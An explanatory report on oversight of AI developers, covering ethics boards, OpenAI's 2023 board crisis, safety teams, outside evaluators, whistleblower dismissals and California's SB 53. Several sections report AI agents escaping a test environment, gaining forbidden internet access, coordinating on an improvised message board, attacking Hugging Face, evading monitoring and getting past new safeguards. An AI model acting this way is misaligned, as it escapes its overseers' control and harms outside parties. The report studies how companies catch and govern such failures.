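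At Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the main reviewers work for the company. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of its own leaders, reviews safety assessments of new models. An earlier DeepMind committee played a key role in releasing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier noted in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leaders on AI. Under a policy Microsoft published in 2025, its executive officers make the final decision on releasing its most capable models. Reviewers like these probably see more technical detail than a part-time director, but to stop a launch they have to go against their bosses.

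### Choosing what a board is for

Schuett and colleagues divided the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company), and its resources. They listed six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess particular risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers.

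A board has the most direct effect when it oversees releases. Besides approving or rejecting a model, it could ask the company to release a smaller version first and wait to see whether anyone misuses it. It could also insist that customers use the model through the company's own servers, which lets the company check who they are and cut off their access. An advisory role depends much more on the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues point out that an ethics board usually can't force directors to act, so its advice will achieve little if they care mainly about profit or prestige.

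An extra reviewer can also make existing ones less careful. Suppose a safety team catches 90% of dangerous faults and a new board catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. If the team relaxes because it expects the board to find any mistakes, and now catches only 80%, then 10% get through, the same share as before the board existed. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling the other teams clearly what the board does and doesn't check.

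A company can set up a review board as a separate legal entity and hire it under a contract. This makes members harder to overrule informally, though the company may be free to let the contract lapse. A board that serves as a contact for whistleblowers needs some independence from management, but it also needs to keep secrets, since leaked details of a dangerous capability could cause harm.

The paper discusses how each choice might reduce risk, but it does not test whether companies with one kind of board have fewer accidents than companies with another.

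### Eight boards in practice

More practical evidence comes from Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, mostly at organisations that use algorithms in fields such as health and finance. Eight had a board that reviewed algorithms:

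| Sector | How the board decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Technology | No power to decide | Not yet settled |
| Health | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before use |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Not yet settled |
| Health | Co-chairs decide | Registered tools, reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | No power to decide | Not specified |
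| Finance | Consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Consensus | No public failures |

Both finance boards reviewed every model, examined the riskier ones more closely and made the work part of members' jobs. The technology board relied on volunteers, read only documentation and could not stop anything. Banks already had strict procedures for checking their models, partly because regulators expect them, so the contrast fits the view that outside pressure produces stronger safeguards. But the comparison covers only two finance boards and one technology board, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

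The measures of a board's success are weak. A board can raise its count of approvals by approving everything, and a lack of public failures may be luck, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were. The number of problems a board catches before a system is used is more informative, though a board that deters bad proposals will have fewer to catch.

The voting rule can make a large difference. Suppose a board of seven reviews a dangerous project, and each member independently has a 40% chance of objecting. At least one will object 97% of the time, so a rule that requires unanimous approval will nearly always stop the project. Under majority voting, stopping it takes four objections, which will happen 29% of the time. But unanimity also blocks more safe projects. If each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe project, the board will block 30% of safe projects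 under unanimity and almost none under majority voting. Real members don't decide independently, because they talk to each other, and one who spots a fault may persuade the rest or give in to them.

People interviewed by Hadley and colleagues considered support from leaders and a good fit with the organisation's existing controls among the most important conditions for a review board's success. They saw the tension with making money as the greatest challenge. Seven interviewees whose organisations had no board thought a board would be promising, and only one, at a small organisation, did not. The interviewees may be more enthusiastic about review boards than others at their organisations, because Hadley and colleagues chose people likely to take an active part in this work.

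### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts in March 2019 and shut it down about a week later. Thousands of employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. The employees had no formal role in the decision, but they influenced Google more that week than the council did. The council never reviewed a project, so its failure is not evidence about whether outside advice works, but it does suggest that a company should find out whether its staff will accept the members before announcing them.

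Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board for three years. Most members advised against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans to develop such drones for schools and did not consult the board first. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in June 2022, according to Schuett and colleagues, and Axon paused the project.

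The resignations and the publicity around them probably achieved what the members' advice had not. But members can resign only once. Axon's next board gave feedback on a limited number of products, and its members knew that the company had ignored the previous board. A threat to resign also works only if customers or the press care, and they are less likely to notice a dispute about an obscure technical test than one about armed drones in schools.

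### Five days without Altman

OpenAI's board had far more formal power than either of these groups. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

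Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well those processes worked. In an essay for The Economist that year, she and McCauley concluded that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

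According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, however, a law firm hired by the board to review Altman's dismissal found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Toner's complaint also amounts to a breakdown in trust. She objected more that directors could not rely on what they heard about safety than that a particular model was dangerous. Neither side is neutral, since Toner and McCauley were defending their decision and the new board was defending Altman's return. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check its conclusion against the evidence.

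One reported incident supports Toner. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote that Altman had told OpenAI's board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. If this is right, the safety board did some work, but OpenAI's directors were misinformed because they learned of its decisions through the chief executive. Managers at Wells Fargo similarly kept the number of dismissals from their board.

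The episode also suggests that a legal power has little effect if nobody will accept its use. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a great deal if the company had collapsed. A month's delay to a model would be much easier for them to accept than the loss of a popular leader. The Safety and Security Committee may therefore find its power easier to use than the old board did, although investors expecting a launch would still object.

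OpenAI has since added more financial expertise to its board. In July 2026 it appointed the chief executives of BNY Mellon and the digital bank Nubank ahead of a possible stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. If OpenAI went public, public shareholders would also have an interest in quick releases.

### The pauses of 2026

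In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

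OpenAI also stopped some other training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the attack and the early results on Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and the company soon began a limited release.

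No public record appears to show what part, if any, the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group played in the August decisions or in those reported in late September. Press accounts attribute the August decisions to the company and quote its executives, including the chief scientist and a vice-president for safety. As of 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety. In late September the Associated Press reported another pause in training, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

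The committee may have insisted on the pauses in private, or managers may have chosen them. If managers chose them, the pauses are evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the committee could impose one on leaders who refused. OpenAI could settle the question without revealing technical secrets by publishing the date of each review, the committee's decision and any conditions attached.

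The Hugging Face attack also shows a gap in safeguards that apply only to releases, because the agents did the damage during testing, before the public could use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, internal use and external release. A committee that votes only on external release would act only at the last of these stages. To prevent a similar attack, it would need to be told about risky tests before they start and have the power to stop them.

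### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December they agreed dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
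|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
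| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers make sense in principle. Suppose a company's monitoring software fails to record some of its agents' actions. The internal team might find the gap by running an agent whose behaviour is known and checking the log against that behaviour. If the team missed the gap or kept quiet, the auditor could run a similar test and tell the committee, which would then not have to rely solely on a manager who had promised to launch the model that month. Since the controls cover training as well as use, they might also catch a problem like the Hugging Face attack.

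However, no company has a legal duty to keep these promises. The signatories accept only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise to meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single test method. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although she heads a firm that sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules for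 auditors.

The government has kept up some pressure since. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December dates make the promises easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so an auditor who starts in December may have to judge the controls against whatever the company has written so far. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding".

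Illinois has gone further with an audit law, SB 315. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise when a launch falls behind schedule. The law's effect will still depend on how independent the auditors are, how much they can see, and whether the state acts on their findings.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The first outside evaluators to work inside OpenAI arrived before the accord. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and they used company devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults that a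 capable company has missed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

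In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

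The evaluators have much less access than an employee does. One critic told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use, and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its researchers, the researchers have to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an engineer who wanted to warn them in confidence about her manager would probably keep quiet. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise.

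OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to talk to more employees. Some limits are reasonable, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry secrets from one to another. But that risk can't easily explain the narrow scope. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including incidents inside the company. The newsletter writer thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the main thing one would expect of an auditor.

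The publication rules are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

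Transluce's rules are tighter, since it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up project of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results inform decisions to release a model. Outsiders might then learn whether anyone at OpenAI has delayed a release because of a bad result.

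## Safety teams and speaking up at AI developers

Outside evaluators spend a few weeks or months at an AI developer, while its safety team, the staff who find, measure and reduce the risks of its models, works there all year and is likely to notice a problem first. But safety teams rarely have the final say on a release. They are in a similar position to an engineer at the valve company who knows that nobody ran the burst test, but whose approval isn't needed to ship the valves.

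### What a team can do without a veto

A safety team without a veto can still test models, warn managers, try to persuade colleagues and, as a last resort, resign.

Test results probably influence managers more than general worries do. If a new model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and the previous one completed 5%, a manager who wants to launch has to explain why the increase doesn't matter. But to run these tests, the safety team needs access to the model, computing power and enough time before launch, and other people in the company control all of these.

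Resigning draws more attention than an internal warning because it costs the employee a salary and often shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed "pacing" the most advanced AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Coxon's resignation may have helped prompt this, but the Hugging Face attack had already put the companies under pressure. Resigning also leaves a company with one fewer person who objects. Financial advisers with more ethics training, for example, left their firms during scandals.

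Earlier interviews with people doing similar work suggest that much depends on the individual. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees described companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad press, and gave staff little reward for preventing harm. Staff lacked clear authority, so they had to rely on their own initiative and on persuading colleagues.

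Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Their companies' policies often had little connection with what teams did, the same decoupling that researchers have found in other industries. Companies prioritised product launches, and ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics they used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to get work done. Ali and colleagues concluded that employees, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took a large personal risk when they raised a concern.

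These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't show how common the problems are at today's leading developers. Anonymous surveys of those developers' staff would help, but good ones are hard to find. The best public evidence comes from disputes, which overrepresent companies and cases where something went wrong.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI closed the team. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

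OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. This could help because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may notice a fault months before a separate team would. But she may answer to a manager whose main goal is to finish the model, much as NASA's safety staff depended on money from the programmes they checked. Whether the change helps probably depends on who decides her pay and promotion.

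Transformer also looked at ten people who contributed to a Superalignment announcement in December 2023, excluding administrative and communications staff. By the following May, only three still worked at OpenAI. Losing seven of the ten in about five months is a heavy loss, but a fair test would compare it with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers.

In 2026 OpenAI also split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that this happened about five months after the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it. Scandinaro stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, while OpenAI's ethics lead and chief futurist left. The company described the change as streamlining. Even after a sensible reorganisation, staff have to find out again who will listen to a warning,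 which is the problem Ali and colleagues described.

### Exit agreements and open letters

In the month OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, the news site Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the restriction.

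A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, because a departing employee can't be sure that she won't be the first. The threat also affects those who know most about a company's problems, since long-serving staff have usually earned the most shares.

That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Five senators then asked the company about its employee agreements and about reports that it had rushed safety tests, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

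In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to drop agreements that forbid criticism, tolerate open criticism, and give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

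A much larger group signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The signatories asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had coined the term "pacing", put their number at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers.

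Signing in large numbers gives employees some protection, because no company could easily dismiss a tenth of its researchers. But a letter like this can only make a general request. An employee who knows that a particular test has no proper monitoring can't ask a thousand colleagues to sign a complaint about it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI employees raised that kind of specific concern months before the July attack. They e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company introduced no further security measures.

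The reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than memories of a conversation. Still, the warnings may have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight. Executives at a large AI company presumably receive many warnings, most of which are not followed by a disaster. The reported reply is more damaging than the fact that the warning came true. A manager could reasonably reject a warning after checking the monitoring and finding it adequate, but the need to meet a release date has no bearing on whether it was adequate.

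OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a separate failure to pass on information. The company says one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity overloaded an internal system, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI fixed some of the faults and resumed its tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

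| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring during tests |
| Late May | A team notices the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | The security team responds to an outage, but its leaders don't know about the message board |
| By 8 July | Staff finish the repairs, and tests resume |
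| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | Investigators connect OpenAI's agents with the attack |

About six weeks before the attack, somebody at OpenAI therefore had some of the important information. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

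The May failure and the ignored e-mails need different remedies. A shared log of unusual behaviour might have been enough if the leaders didn't know what another team had seen, but it would not help much if executives had already heard the warning and put the schedule first.

Outsiders who warned OpenAI about its security also had mixed results. Researchers at the security company Hacktron said OpenAI at first objected to how they had broken into its systems. Its head of information security called their efforts "pretty sad", though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation said his team's report stalled in the official programme for reporting software faults until he contacted friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly. Rakova and colleagues heard about the same reliance on personal contacts. It doesn't help people who don't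 know the right employee, and they are the main people an official channel is meant to serve.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took security reports seriously, had internal channels for safety concerns and had acted immediately on the faults outside researchers found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents with their models, so OpenAI's management can't be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo, now a critic of the company, blamed very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, but said its competitors were not much better.

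No independent body has published an account of who knew what at OpenAI, as the Columbia board did for NASA. METR and Redwood Research concentrated on what the agents did and why. Their inquiry was limited, and people at OpenAI disagreed about how much they should see. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued internally that METR might not get enough access. The evidence on management therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and from employees who criticised it, and both have an interest in how people interpret the events.

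### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since begun sending automated alerts directly to researchers and security engineers, who pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to The Next Web (2026). The company also told two members of Congress that it was building systems to shut models down automatically.

Under the 30-minute rule, an activity stops unless somebody shows that it is safe, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. An employee therefore doesn't have to win an argument with a manager who is worried about a deadline. But the rule applies only to problems that set off an alert, so it would not have helped the two employees who complained that the monitoring was inadequate.

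In October OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the company already knew what to look for. In September a model got past newly introduced safeguards, and a later review found other unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed.

OpenAI also seems to have listened to some warnings by then. According to DT Next, it said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI's staff helping to stop a release, but it doesn't show that staff can expect the same response when the company is under less scrutiny.

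### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days later OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni had also led an influential 2025 paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. These notes can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't, so both men wanted developers to avoid designs that would make the notes less informative.

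Hindustan Times reports that over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking developers to rule out designs of this kind. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak was also in contact with him, through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

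On 1 September the technology news site The Information published details of a new technique that it said OpenAI had used in Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

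Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ from its public explanation:

| | What the researcher reports being told | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and deleting messages is normal security practice |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
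| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

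OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, that it forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail account itself.

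### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge how serious the matter was. Nobody has shown that any of the three gave The Information its story, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for its public silence. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and describing a leaked secret could reveal more of it. These reasons apply less to what OpenAI told the researchers themselves, since it could have given each of them a written explanation without making anything public.

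Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so. The company had also appointed him to work with METR, even though he said he had complained that METR might not get enough access.

The three were among OpenAI's most outspoken safety researchers, which raises suspicion of retaliation but doesn't establish it. An investigation into a leak naturally starts with people who talk to outsiders, and at OpenAI these included people who argued for outside oversight. An honest investigation could therefore have identified the same three people as a search for a pretext. A better test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened e-mail by mistake. If it only warned them, retaliation would be much more likely.

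Another possible explanation, between retaliation and a serious leak, is that managers treated careless or ambiguous conduct as disloyalty after a summer of security failures. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

The dismissals also resemble an earlier case. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal reports that Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also claimed that the company really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. The repetition could mean that OpenAI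 punishes critics, or that it is strict about secrets and safety researchers are more likely than others to share documents with outsiders.

### The effect on colleagues

Colleagues may become more cautious whatever the true reason for the dismissals, because they know that three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs but don't know what those people did wrong. Suppose a researcher would lose $4 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of being dismissed for talking frankly to an evaluator, her expected loss is $40,000. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, her expected loss rises to $200,000, even though no policy has changed.

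Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, and frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to contact a dismissed friend. OpenAI could test his claim with an anonymous survey run by an outside party, ideally repeating questions that staff had answered before October.

In an open letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve its ability to monitor models, keep up open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. The recipients included board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of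 trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly and agreed with the letter's main recommendations.

Clear rules would help even if they were strict. In October Anthropic announced that its staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models. That rule would keep outsiders from learning about the kind of change that worried Balesni and Korbak. But an employee who reads it knows which conversations could get her into trouble, so she has less reason to avoid the others.

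thezvi argues that OpenAI's support for open discussion means little by itself, because the company would have expressed it in any case. On this view, it needs to do something costly, such as visibly protecting or promoting the next employee who embarrasses it. The research on culture supports this, since employees learn more from whom a company promotes than from its statements.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else after they raised concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members also criticised OpenAI for leaving the two employees' warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress. They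 asked for answers by 13 November, but their letter could not compel the company to reply.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees at developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company who supervises the employee or can investigate the problem.

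Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. These deadlines address a common problem with reporting lines, that nobody responds, but they are slow compared with the pace of the 2026 incidents. If the team that noticed the agents' message board in late May had used such a channel, it would have been due an update by late June, but the directors might not have heard until after the attack.

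An employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model has a strong legal position, but the list of protected reports does not include giving the same facts to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, even if the evaluator would understand them much better. Balesni's and Korbak's internal warnings might qualify if they described a serious enough danger. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that a protected report probably contributed to it. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason.

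SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it defines involve physical harm. One category requires no injury, but it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could therefore argue that a serious hack that hurt nobody falls outside the definition.

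OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. That year, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and ruled out agreements that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Policies like these help employees hold the company to its word, but the company can usually rewrite them without anyone else's approval.

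### Asking for a healthy culture

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the EU market, as The Next Web notes, so signatories have a reason to take the code seriously.

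The code gives examples of a healthy culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and they actively use the reporting channels. These are better signs than a low number of complaints. The code also lists informing staff of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

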